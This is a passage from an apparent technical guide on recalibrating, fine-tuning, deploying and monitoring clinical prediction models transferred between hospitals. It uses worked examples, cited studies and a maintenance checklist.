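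The odds of the event were 1 to 9 at the original hospital and are 1 to 19 at the new one, so the adjustment multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 9/19, or about 0.47. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 0.47 gives odds of 0.20, which is a risk of about 17%.

Suppose a transferred model predicts a 35% risk for patients whose true risk is 20%, and staff want an alert when the true risk reaches 20%. They can correct the probabilities and set the threshold at 20%, or leave the probabilities alone and set it at 35%. Both options flag the same patients, but only the first shows the doctor the correct risk.

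This formula needs only the local outcome rate. A hospital with outcomes for individual patients should estimate the constant from them instead, by fitting the calibration regression with the slope held at 1. The result makes the average prediction equal the observed rate. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly

a ± 1.96 × √(1/E + 1/(N − E)),

where N is the number of patients and E the number who had the event. With 50 events among 1,000 patients, the margin is 0.28. With 10 events among 200 it is 0.64, so an estimate of −0.75 could really be anything from −1.4 to −0.1.

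### When prevalence is not the only difference

The shortcut assumes that patients with the event look the same at both hospitals, as do patients without it, and that only the proportions of the two groups differ. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating prediction* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples where this assumption fails.

A model that predicts death within six months of a serious head injury was trained on data from trials in which 24% of patients died. In a later European survey, 34% died. Adjusting the model for the difference in death rates alone would add 0.49 to every patient's log odds, raising a 30% risk to 41%. But the adjustment estimated from the survey patients' outcomes was −0.01. The model's predictions were already high enough on average because the patients' recorded condition accounted for the extra deaths, so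 adjusting for the death rate would have counted their condition twice.

The other model predicts whether a prostate cancer is small and slow-growing. Among the men in its training data, 20% had such a cancer, compared with 49% of the men whose cancers were found by a Dutch screening programme. The shortcut raises a predicted probability of 20% to 49%, but the constant estimated from the screened men's outcomes, 2.58, raises it to 77%. The shortcut is therefore a stopgap until the hospital has collected enough outcomes of its own.

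### Correcting the slope as well

If the calibration slope is below 1 as well, the hospital can correct both faults with two numbers:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p).

Suppose the hospital with a 5% event rate fits this regression and gets b = 0.8 and a = −1.19.

| Original prediction | New intercept only (a = −0.75) | New intercept and slope (a = −1.19, b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
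| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 17% | 13% |
| 60% | 42% | 30% |

The two corrections give the same risk for a patient originally predicted to be at 10%, and they differ increasingly for patients further above or below that. The constant changes along with the slope, so an analyst has to use both values from the same regression. Combining a slope of 0.8 with the earlier constant of −0.75 would give the patient at 10% a corrected risk of 7.6% instead of 5%.

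The slope takes more data to estimate than the intercept. For a model with an AUROC of about 0.76, the standard error of the slope is roughly 1/√E when events are uncommon, where E is the number of events. With 100 events, an estimate of 0.8 has a confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.0, so a hospital with fewer events can hardly tell a slope of 0.8 from the ideal slope of 1.

### Re-estimating weights

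If one input means something different at the new hospital, the ranking suffers and the hospital has to change that input's weight. Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, describe a two-step method that corrects the intercept and slope and then adjusts selected weights:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p) + Σ γ_j x_j.

Here x_j is the value of input j, and γ_j is the extra change in its weight, which is zero for every input the analyst does not adjust individually. Suppose a sepsis model gives a weight of 1.5 to having had a lactate test, and the new hospital's surgeons order that test before routine operations. If the local data give b = 0.9 and γ = −1.2, the weight becomes 0.9 × 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.15, and having had the test has little effect on the predicted risk. To choose which weights to change, the analyst can use a statistical test or ask clinicians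 who know how the two hospitals differ.

Re-estimating every weight discards what the developers learned about how strongly each input predicts the outcome. A compromise is to let all the weights change but add a penalty, λ Σ γ_j², where γ_j is the difference between weight j and its value in the recalibrated model. A very large λ gives the recalibrated model and a λ of zero gives a complete refit. A value in between can be chosen by cross-validation.

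Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, tried this on a model for pregnancies that ultrasound cannot locate. The model estimates the probabilities that the pregnancy has failed, is normally placed, or is ectopic, meaning that it is growing outside the womb and can be dangerous. The developers had data from only 197 women, 12 of whom had ectopic pregnancies. The penalty improved calibration when the team updated the model with data from 1,422 later patients at the same hospital and 873 at another.

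With three outcomes, recalibration also has less of an advantage over a complete refit. Here it required estimating six parameters instead of eight, and it can change the ranking of patients, which it cannot do with two outcomes. The team still recommends a complete refit only when there are many patients with each outcome.

### Choosing a step by closed testing

An analyst who tries every correction and keeps the one that fits best will nearly always choose the complete refit, because it has the most freedom to follow chance patterns. Vergouwe and colleagues propose a fixed sequence of tests, called closed testing, that accepts a larger change only on strong evidence. Each test uses the statistic

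D = 2 × (log-likelihood of the complete refit − log-likelihood of the simpler version),

which measures how much better the refit matches the local outcomes. For a model with p weights besides the intercept, the steps are:

1. Compare the refit with the original model, using a chi-squared distribution with p + 1 degrees of freedom. If D is not significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise compare the refit with the model that has a new intercept, using p degrees of freedom. If D is not significant, adopt the new intercept.
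3. Otherwise compare the refit with the model that has a new intercept and slope, using p − 1 degrees of freedom. If D is not significant, adopt that version, and if it is, adopt the refit.

The fixed order keeps the chance of changing a model that needs no change close to the chosen 5%. In simulations, that chance was between 5% and 8%, and it was highest in small samples.

The prostate model had seven weights, and the team had data on 278 screened men. Comparing the complete refit with the original model gave D = 326, so some change was necessary. Comparing the refit with the model that had only a new intercept gave D = 7.3, about what seven unnecessary changes would add by chance, so the procedure chose the new intercept. The complete refit would have been worse for future patients. Its calibration slope, corrected for overfitting, was 0.86, and it fell to 0.76 when the team refitted the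 model on only the first 100 men. The refit also changed the weight of one biopsy grade from −0.30 to +0.37, although there was no good evidence that its effect had changed.

A large sample creates the opposite problem, because the test detects differences too small to matter. For a model of serious bacterial infection in feverish children, closed testing on 2,019 patients selected a complete refit, which raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.77. The head injury model gained as little. A hospital can reasonably keep the simpler version if its net benefit on later patients is about the same.

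*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that closed testing often selected little or no change. Applied every quarter for six years, the procedure selected no change 12 times, a new intercept three times, a new intercept and slope four times, and a refit five times.

### How much updating helped cardiovascular models

The Tufts review, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, tested whether these corrections make models safer to act on. For 132 pairings of a published model with patients from a clinical trial, the team calculated net benefit at thresholds equal to the outcome rate among those patients, half that rate and twice that rate. A model counted as harmful if, at any of these thresholds, treating everyone or treating no one had a higher net benefit than using the model.

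| Version of the model | Pairings with no harm at any threshold |
|---|---|
| As published | 22 (17%) |
| New intercept | 53 (40%) |
| New intercept and slope | 87 (66%) |
| All weights re-estimated | No further improvement |

A new intercept removed the harm in every pairing when the threshold equalled the outcome rate. At that threshold, the decision depends only on whether a patient's risk is above or below average, and a model with the right average and some ability to rank patients usually gets that right. Identifying very low-risk patients who can skip a treatment, or very high-risk patients who need an unusual one, depends on predictions at the ends of the risk scale, where an error in the slope matters most.

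How much a new intercept helped also depended on the condition. Models for acute heart failure had a median slope of 0.87, and a new intercept alone removed 81% of their average calibration error. Models for chronic heart failure had a median slope of 0.46, and a new intercept removed only 23% of their error. A new slope then removed 94% of what was left.

The team seems to have measured these gains on the same trial patients it used for the corrections, so they are probably somewhat too large. Re-estimating the weights benefits most from this overlap, so it is more telling that it still did not increase the number of harmless models. A third of the pairings stayed harmful even with a new intercept and slope. Many of these models ranked patients poorly, particularly those predicting first heart attacks and strokes in the general population, whose median AUROC was 0.63. More than 20% of that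 group were still harmful at the extreme thresholds after the team re-estimated every weight.

### Fine-tuning a neural network

A neural network has too many weights for closed testing. Fine-tuning starts from the imported weights and moves them in small steps that reduce the error on local patients:

w ← w − η × (gradient of the local error).

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step.

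With few patients, the network soon overfits. A network with 25 inputs and one hidden layer of 20 units has 541 weights, and a small hospital may have only 40 cases. As training continues, the error on those cases keeps falling while the error on new patients begins to rise. Analysts therefore hold some patients back and end training when the error on them stops improving. They can also use a very small learning rate, or freeze most of the network and train only its last layer, which leaves far fewer weights to estimate.

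### Three ways to reuse a COVID-19 model in four NHS trusts

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared using a model unchanged, adjusting its threshold and fine-tuning it. The models used blood tests and vital signs to estimate whether an emergency patient had COVID-19. The team trained a small neural network at each of four English hospital groups (trusts) and transferred it to the other three. They fine-tuned it on half of the receiving trust's training patients, and used separate local patients to set each new threshold for a sensitivity of 85%. The table shows the average results of the imported models at each trust.

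| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in the test | 2,012 | 384 | 91 | 29 |
| AUROC, as is or with a new threshold | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, trained locally | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| Sensitivity, as is | 76% | 67% | 71% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, new threshold | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |
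| Sensitivity, fine-tuned | 81% | 80% | 86% | 86% |

Fine-tuning raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. Moving the threshold recovered nearly all the lost sensitivity without access to the network, but it produced more false positives. Fine-tuned models performed nearly as well as locally trained ones while using half the training data, which would matter most at a trust with few cases. Bedfordshire was such a trust, but its test set had only 29 cases, too few to rank the methods reliably.

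Even the models used "as is" were partly adjusted to local patients. The team assumed that a trust would not receive the developers' preprocessing, so it filled in missing values and rescaled every input using the receiving trust's own patients. This removes some differences between laboratories and may be one reason the AUROCs held up. The data come from the first two waves of the pandemic, and the network had a single hidden layer, so the study is a weak guide to fine-tuning today's much larger networks.

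### What a network loses during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also erase some of what a network learned at its first hospital, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. King, Krueger and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*. They trained networks on intensive care records from Boston, fine-tuned them on records from hospitals in one of four US regions, and tested them on patients from both Boston and the new region.

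Two remedies were available. Replay mixes stored Boston patients into the new training data. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the error on the new patients:

(λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)².

w_i* is the Boston value of weight i, and F_i measures how strongly the Boston predictions depend on it, so the weights that mattered most in Boston change least. The combined method uses this penalty with a modified form of replay. The table shows the AUROC for recognising 25 diagnoses, averaged over Boston and the new region. The network scored 0.763 in Boston before it was transferred.

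| Region | Plain fine-tuning | Penalty | Replay | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.728 | 0.744 |
| Midwest | 0.661 | 0.658 | 0.720 | 0.731 |
| West | 0.669 | 0.679 | 0.725 | 0.732 |
| Northeast | 0.677 | 0.679 | 0.718 | 0.722 |

Most of the improvement came from replay, and the penalty alone had almost no effect. The gains were smaller for predicting death in hospital, where plain fine-tuning already averaged about 0.85 and the combined method between 0.86 and 0.88. No method was consistently best for predicting death within the next 24 hours. For remaining length of stay, agreement between predicted and true values (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.33 in Boston to below 0.10 after plain fine-tuning, and no remedy raised it above 0.23.

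The regions' records differed from Boston's in ways that would make fine-tuning hard. Staff in the Northeast recorded coma scores about once every two hours, three to four times as often as in Boston. Records listed hardening of the heart's arteries for 32% of patients in Boston and 1% to 4% in the regions, a gap so wide that it probably reflects differences in how hospitals record the diagnosis as well as differences in their patients.

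These scores can mislead a receiving hospital, because it does not treat patients in Boston. Forgetting matters to it only if the lost knowledge would have helped its own patients, such as those with conditions too rare to appear often in its records. An average over Boston and the region does not distinguish that loss from harmless forgetting, and the benchmark includes no network trained on the region alone. Forgetting matters more to a company or hospital group that wants one network to serve all its sites.

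Replay also requires the Boston hospital to share patient records (between 500 and 3,500 training examples in these experiments), which privacy rules may forbid. King and colleagues also used stored records to calculate the penalty, but in principle a developer could calculate the F values itself and publish them with the weights.

### Rebuilding the model

A transferred model can perform so poorly on local patients that it isn't worth adjusting. The Criticality Index predicts whether a child in hospital will be in intensive care or on an ordinary ward between 6 and 30 hours later. Its developers trained four neural networks, one for each six-hour window, on data from many American hospitals. The networks had AUROCs of about 0.95 on a test set that simulated a children's hospital. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* (Patel, Trujillo-Rivera and colleagues, 2024) reports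 AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.55, about chance level, at Children's National Hospital in Washington, which had supplied none of the training data. At a threshold of 0.5, the networks identified fewer than 1% of the periods that children spent in intensive care there.

The team rebuilt the networks using data from the hospital's own patients, with the same inputs and methods. On children left out of the training, the new networks had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.94 and were well calibrated.

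Patel, Trujillo-Rivera and colleagues blame local rules for the fall from 0.95 to chance. The hospital sends every child under three who needs continuous asthma medication to intensive care, along with every patient who needs hourly neurological checks, and other hospitals may not. Such rules would lower accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain so large a fall, since most children in intensive care are still there a few hours later and their treatment looks very different from ward care. The old and new networks also shared at least 70% of their 30 most influential inputs. A fault in how the hospital's data reached the imported networks, which take 143 categories of drugs, would produce the same result. Rebuilding the networks would hide such a fault, because the new ones would learn from the data in whatever form they arrived.

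The AUROC of the rebuilt networks also overstates their value as a warning. Only 3% of admissions involved a move from an ordinary ward to intensive care, so most of the score came from children who stayed where they were. At a threshold set for 95% sensitivity overall, the networks correctly predicted 73% to 81% of the moves among the 124 test patients who made one, and between a third and a half of the periods they flagged were spent in intensive care.

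The study tested unchanged networks and rebuilt ones but not fine-tuned ones, so it does not show whether fine-tuning would have been enough. Children's National could rebuild because it had 29,037 admissions to train on. A hospital with a tenth as many would have more reason to trace the fault in its data first, and then to try fine-tuning.

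## Putting a transferred model into use and maintaining it

A model can pass its local test and still fail to help patients, because a prediction helps only if someone acts on it in time. Suppose a sepsis model is equally accurate at two hospitals. At each, it flags 60 of every 100 patients with sepsis, but doctors already suspect sepsis in 40 of those 60, so alerts can help only the other 20. At the first hospital, a dedicated team answers 90% of alerts in time, so 18 patients get earlier treatment. At the second, ward nurses answer alerts between other duties and get to 30% in time, so only six patients do.

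Wiesenfeld, Aphinyanaphongs and Nov (2022), in *AI model transferability in healthcare*, compare this to the gap between a drug's results in trials and in ordinary care. Over three years, they used observation, interviews and surveys to study prediction models in one multi-hospital health system, including models for sepsis, ward deterioration and breast cancer screening. Their article is a short commentary without figures, so it is more useful for identifying what can go wrong at a second hospital than for estimating how often it does.

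### What stays behind at the first hospital

Wiesenfeld and colleagues developed a model that predicts adverse events in COVID-19 patients and gave it to a team of clinical alert nurses, who visit the wards and watch patients at risk. The nurses used the scores to decide whom to see first, to find patients who might need early transfer to intensive care, and to plan care with the ward nurses. A hospital without such a team has to decide who will read the scores, who will call the doctor and who will check that the model still works. Giving the scores directly to ward nurses may not work, because they are trained mostly to respond to a patient's present condition, whereas physicians are also trained to predict.

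Staff are more likely to trust a model if they helped to develop it or if a respected colleague vouches for it. That colleague's influence seldom reaches other hospitals and fades quickly when they leave. The receiving hospital therefore needs its own clinical champion and someone ready to succeed them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes interviews with 21 leaders at 15 American medical centres that had installed sepsis tools. Winning clinicians' acceptance was especially difficult, and machine learning models met more distrust than simple rules.

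The money a model saves can also change from one place to another. In the United Kingdom, two radiologists commonly read each breast scan, so a model that replaces the second reader saves money. It saves nothing in the United States, where one radiologist commonly reads each scan. Patients also gain less from a sepsis model at a hospital that already treats sepsis well.

Large hospitals can set up a unit to test models, win support for them and install them, but small hospitals rarely have enough work to justify one.

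To help the receiving hospital judge whether a model will work there, Wiesenfeld and colleagues want developers to send more than the code and a label stating the model's purpose, data and limits:

| What to send | What it should cover |
|---|---|
| An implementation plan | Training materials, how alerts reach staff, and how to measure performance |
| Roles | Who interprets, monitors and acts on the scores, described by function and not by local job title |
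| Actions | What each team member should do after a given prediction |
| The original setting | Conditions that affect the benefit, such as the sepsis rate before the model went live |
| Finances | Installation costs, long-term savings and any new revenue |

For the COVID-19 model, a response plan needs to describe the job, such as "a nurse without assigned patients reviews each new high score", because a hospital without a "clinical alert nurse" can't use a plan that only names that role. Wiesenfeld and colleagues also advise designing the alert and the response together, since changing when the alert fires changes who is free to answer it.

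### Organisations that carry models between hospitals

An EHR vendor can install a model in software the hospital already runs. This removes much of the technical work, but the hospital must still find staff to handle the alerts. A hospital network can spread the cost of an analytics unit over many sites, though Wiesenfeld and colleagues warn that central projects often fail to reach every part of a large network.

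Some companies now license models that hospitals built for themselves. Vega Health, which grew out of Duke University, launched in late 2025 with a marketplace of such models. It tests a model on the customer's own patients, helps fit it into the staff's work and monitors it afterwards. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health licenses AI models from Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation* (June 2026), Vega was live at two community health systems and shared revenue with the developers. Its chief executive, Mark Sendak, said the company would advise against buying a model that failed the local test. But a company that earns money when hospitals adopt models has a financial interest in the test result, so the hospital should choose the test patients, the outcome definition and the pass mark itself.

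In June 2026, Vega Health and the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation (PCCI) announced a deal to license five of PCCI's predictive models to health systems nationwide. PCCI is a non-profit that builds models for Parkland, Dallas County's public health system. Yesil's *Scaling Safety-Net AI Beyond Single Hospitals* reported the deal as new in October. It also lists a model for children's asthma readmissions, which is not among the five, and credits the five with flagging nearly three million people, a figure that Fierce Healthcare gives for all of PCCI's models.

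All the evidence of benefit in the June announcement comes from Parkland. PCCI says that its model for adverse drug reactions, which directs pharmacists to high-risk patients, has prevented more than 2,000 reactions and avoided over $17 million in costs. The announcement gives no comparison group, which is needed to estimate how many reactions were prevented. The ward sepsis model fired on average 19 hours before patients typically received antibiotics, compared with 1.5 hours for other models. A low alert threshold can also produce early warnings, and the announcement gives no figure for false alerts. The model for violence against staff predicted 77% of incidents, but the announcement does not report what share of its warnings were correct. These results are good reasons to test the models elsewhere, but they do not show that any of them has helped patients at a second health system.

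Better evidence comes from deployments across several hospitals, such as Kaiser Permanente's staged rollout. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) summarises a prospective study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, in 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%. The study did not randomise response speed, so some of the difference may exist because clinicians responded faster to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise. The result still fits the opening example because it links the benefit to how quickly a clinician responded.

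### Drift after the model goes live

A model with fixed weights can lose accuracy as the hospital changes, a process called drift. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months without changing them.

| Model | AUROC: before use, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: before use, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
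| Deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two models, calibration worsened well before ranking did, so a hospital that watched only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The scan model's ranking worsened from the start. Missing inputs, late inputs and changes in which inputs were available tracked the loss of calibration more closely than changes in the patients did. A hospital can measure these input problems when the model runs, whereas the outcomes took from a day to two months to arrive. The study covers four models in one organisation, but input checks take so little effort that this is enough evidence to adopt them.

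A change of file format can affect a model's output. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, exported one eye scan in three formats and ran the same network on each. The network marked the tissue correctly in only one format.

### When a useful model spoils its own data

Drift also arises because staff act on the predictions. Suppose that, without treatment, 100 of every 1,000 patients have a 40% risk of an event and the other 900 have a 2% risk. The model predicts both risks correctly, and staff treat anyone above 25%. Treatment halves the risk, so 20 of the 100 high-risk patients have the event instead of 40. The model's measured performance falls, with its AUROC dropping from 0.81 to 0.72 and its calibration slope from 1 to 0.72, even though it still predicts the risk without treatment correctly.

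If an analyst retrains the model on these records, it will predict a 20% risk for such patients. That is below the threshold, so the alerts stop, staff no longer treat these patients early, and their risk goes back to 40%.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the effects of using and retraining models with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked, and held sensitivity at 90%. After one retraining, the specificity of a model that predicted death fell by 9–39%. A death model built after the hospital had started using a kidney injury model lost 8–15% of its specificity, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's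 effective accuracy by 1–28%. These results come from simulations, and real hospitals seldom know how often staff follow a model or how much the treatment helps.

The slope of 0.72 in the example is close to what Kopanitsa found for the deterioration and sepsis models, the two whose scores prompted staff to step up care. Kopanitsa's regressions did not include the treatment that followed an alert, so some of the apparent decline could be due to patients benefiting from that treatment.

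The loop can also work in the opposite direction, when a low predicted chance of survival leads a hospital to withhold treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a group of transplant patients, so they don't receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients, even if better machines could by then save some of them.

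Accuracy would not expose this error, so a hospital can't decide whether to keep a model from its accuracy alone. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, as predicted, and the AUROC rises. The team also proves, for a simple case, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after staff start using it has not changed any outcomes, and so was useless for the decision.

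### Keeping a fair comparison

One remedy is a holdout set, a random group of patients whose scores the software calculates but does not show to doctors. These patients can receive all the usual treatments. Comparing their outcomes with everyone else's measures the model's benefit, and their records are safe to use for retraining.

Patients in the holdout set miss the model's benefit. If the hospital in the example holds out 10% of patients, two more in every 1,000 will have the event. The holdout set would include only about six events for every 1,000 patients at the hospital, so collecting 100 would take about 17,000 patients and lead to about 34 extra events. A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year would need more than three years. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives methods for finding the size that best balances the harm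 to those held out against the accuracy of the updated model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that such sets are generally necessary, but accepts that other options are sometimes better. The case for a holdout set is strongest when nobody yet knows whether the model helps, and it weakens as evidence of benefit builds up.

A hospital that can't justify a holdout set can record which patients' care the model influenced, as Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends. Analysts can then exclude those patients or adjust for their treatment. Both methods are weaker than a random holdout because treated patients differ from untreated ones.

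### One model becomes many

Local tuning adds to the work. Wong and colleagues report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of Epic's sepsis model by August 2025. Dutta and colleagues explain that Epic supplied Mass General Brigham with the design, the list of inputs and the training settings. The hospital's own team matched the inputs to its records and trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters. If every organisation did the same, 95 models would share one name, and refitting them once a year would produce 475 more in five years.

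A good test result at Emory is then evidence for the shared design, but little evidence about how well the weights running in Michigan perform. When one hospital finds a fault, the others need to know whether it lies in the design, which affects them all, or in that hospital's training data. Each hospital should therefore store every score with the version of the model, the preprocessing code and the threshold that produced the alert.

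Versions of a model can diverge unintentionally. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency admissions. The developers of its fourth version could not take the trained model out of the secure system where they built it, because the model might reveal patient data. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024), they rebuilt the data preparation elsewhere until every input matched, then trained the model again. The two models could not be identical because the software and the split of the data differed, so the team compared their AUROC and calibration.

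Pooled monitoring could spare small hospitals some of this work. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI programme tracks how imaging models perform in practice. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, tests a shared service in simulation. Such services will work only if hospitals report which version of a model they run.

### Who does the maintenance

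For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 clinicians, informatics specialists, computer scientists and legal experts. Nearly all of them knew that models degrade, but none described a well-resourced system for detecting this. One had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have a reason not to look for problems, since the law does not always hold them liable for harms they did not know about. Most interviewees had academic ties, and hospitals with fewer specialists are unlikely to do better.

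Researchers have little incentive to fill the gap. Ong and colleagues argue that journals and funders should treat retraining as research in its own right, because it is still unclear how many local records are enough, how large a drop in performance justifies an update, and whether an update harms some groups of patients. They describe two cases from their own work. A network that measures a layer at the back of the eye, trained on healthy eyes, failed on eyes with macular degeneration until the team fine-tuned it on newly labelled scans. Another, trained on one manufacturer's scanner, failed on an older device. To avoid new labelling, the team had the original network label the new scans and trained a copy on those labels, adding deliberate distortions to make the copy less sensitive to the scanner. Both updates required access to the original network. Ong and colleagues show sample images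 but no accuracy figures, so these cases do not answer the open questions about retraining.

Updating a model only when monitoring shows a need can keep it better calibrated than retraining it on a fixed schedule. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a kidney injury model that its team updated this way. Over six years the team retrained it once and recalibrated it twice, and it was better calibrated than under the alternatives, which included retraining every year.

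Before signing a contract, the hospital should find out who may make such updates under the device rules. *Artificial intelligence in orthopaedics should be built with surgeons* (2026) recommends contracts that guarantee access to local performance figures, assign responsibility for retraining, and set the conditions for suspending the model or restoring an earlier version.

### A checklist for the hospital

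The hospital should name a person for each row before the model goes live and put the first review dates in their calendars. The limits below are starting points, and the hospital should replace them with its own after the silent test.

| What to check | Owner | Review | Pause or switch off when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, late or implausible inputs | Data engineer | Daily, automatically | An important input stops arriving or changes unit |
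| Alerts per day, share answered in time, overrides | Lead nurse or physician | Weekly for three months, then monthly | Staff answer fewer than half in time, even after a change of threshold |
| Calibration, AUROC and net benefit, overall and by subgroup | Analyst | Every quarter, or every 100 events | Net benefit stays below zero after recalibration, among patients whose care the model did not influence |
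| Outcomes compared with similar patients without alerts | Medical director | Yearly | Patients do worse, or two reviews find no benefit |
| Version, threshold and training data | Analyst | At every change | Nobody can say which version is running |
| Upgrades to the EHR, laboratory or scanners | IT lead | Before each upgrade | The model has not passed a new silent test |
| Staffing, contract and vendor support | Executive sponsor | Yearly, and when an owner leaves | A role stays empty for a month |

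The last column deliberately omits a fall in AUROC, because it can mean that the model is working. A fall should still prompt an investigation. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) likewise treats retraining as an option once staff have found the cause, and calls for a documented way to restore the previous version.

The lead nurse or physician needs authority to pause the model without waiting for a committee. By the time it is paused, staff may have stopped doing the checks they did before the model was introduced, so the hospital should keep the older procedure written down and have staff practise it.
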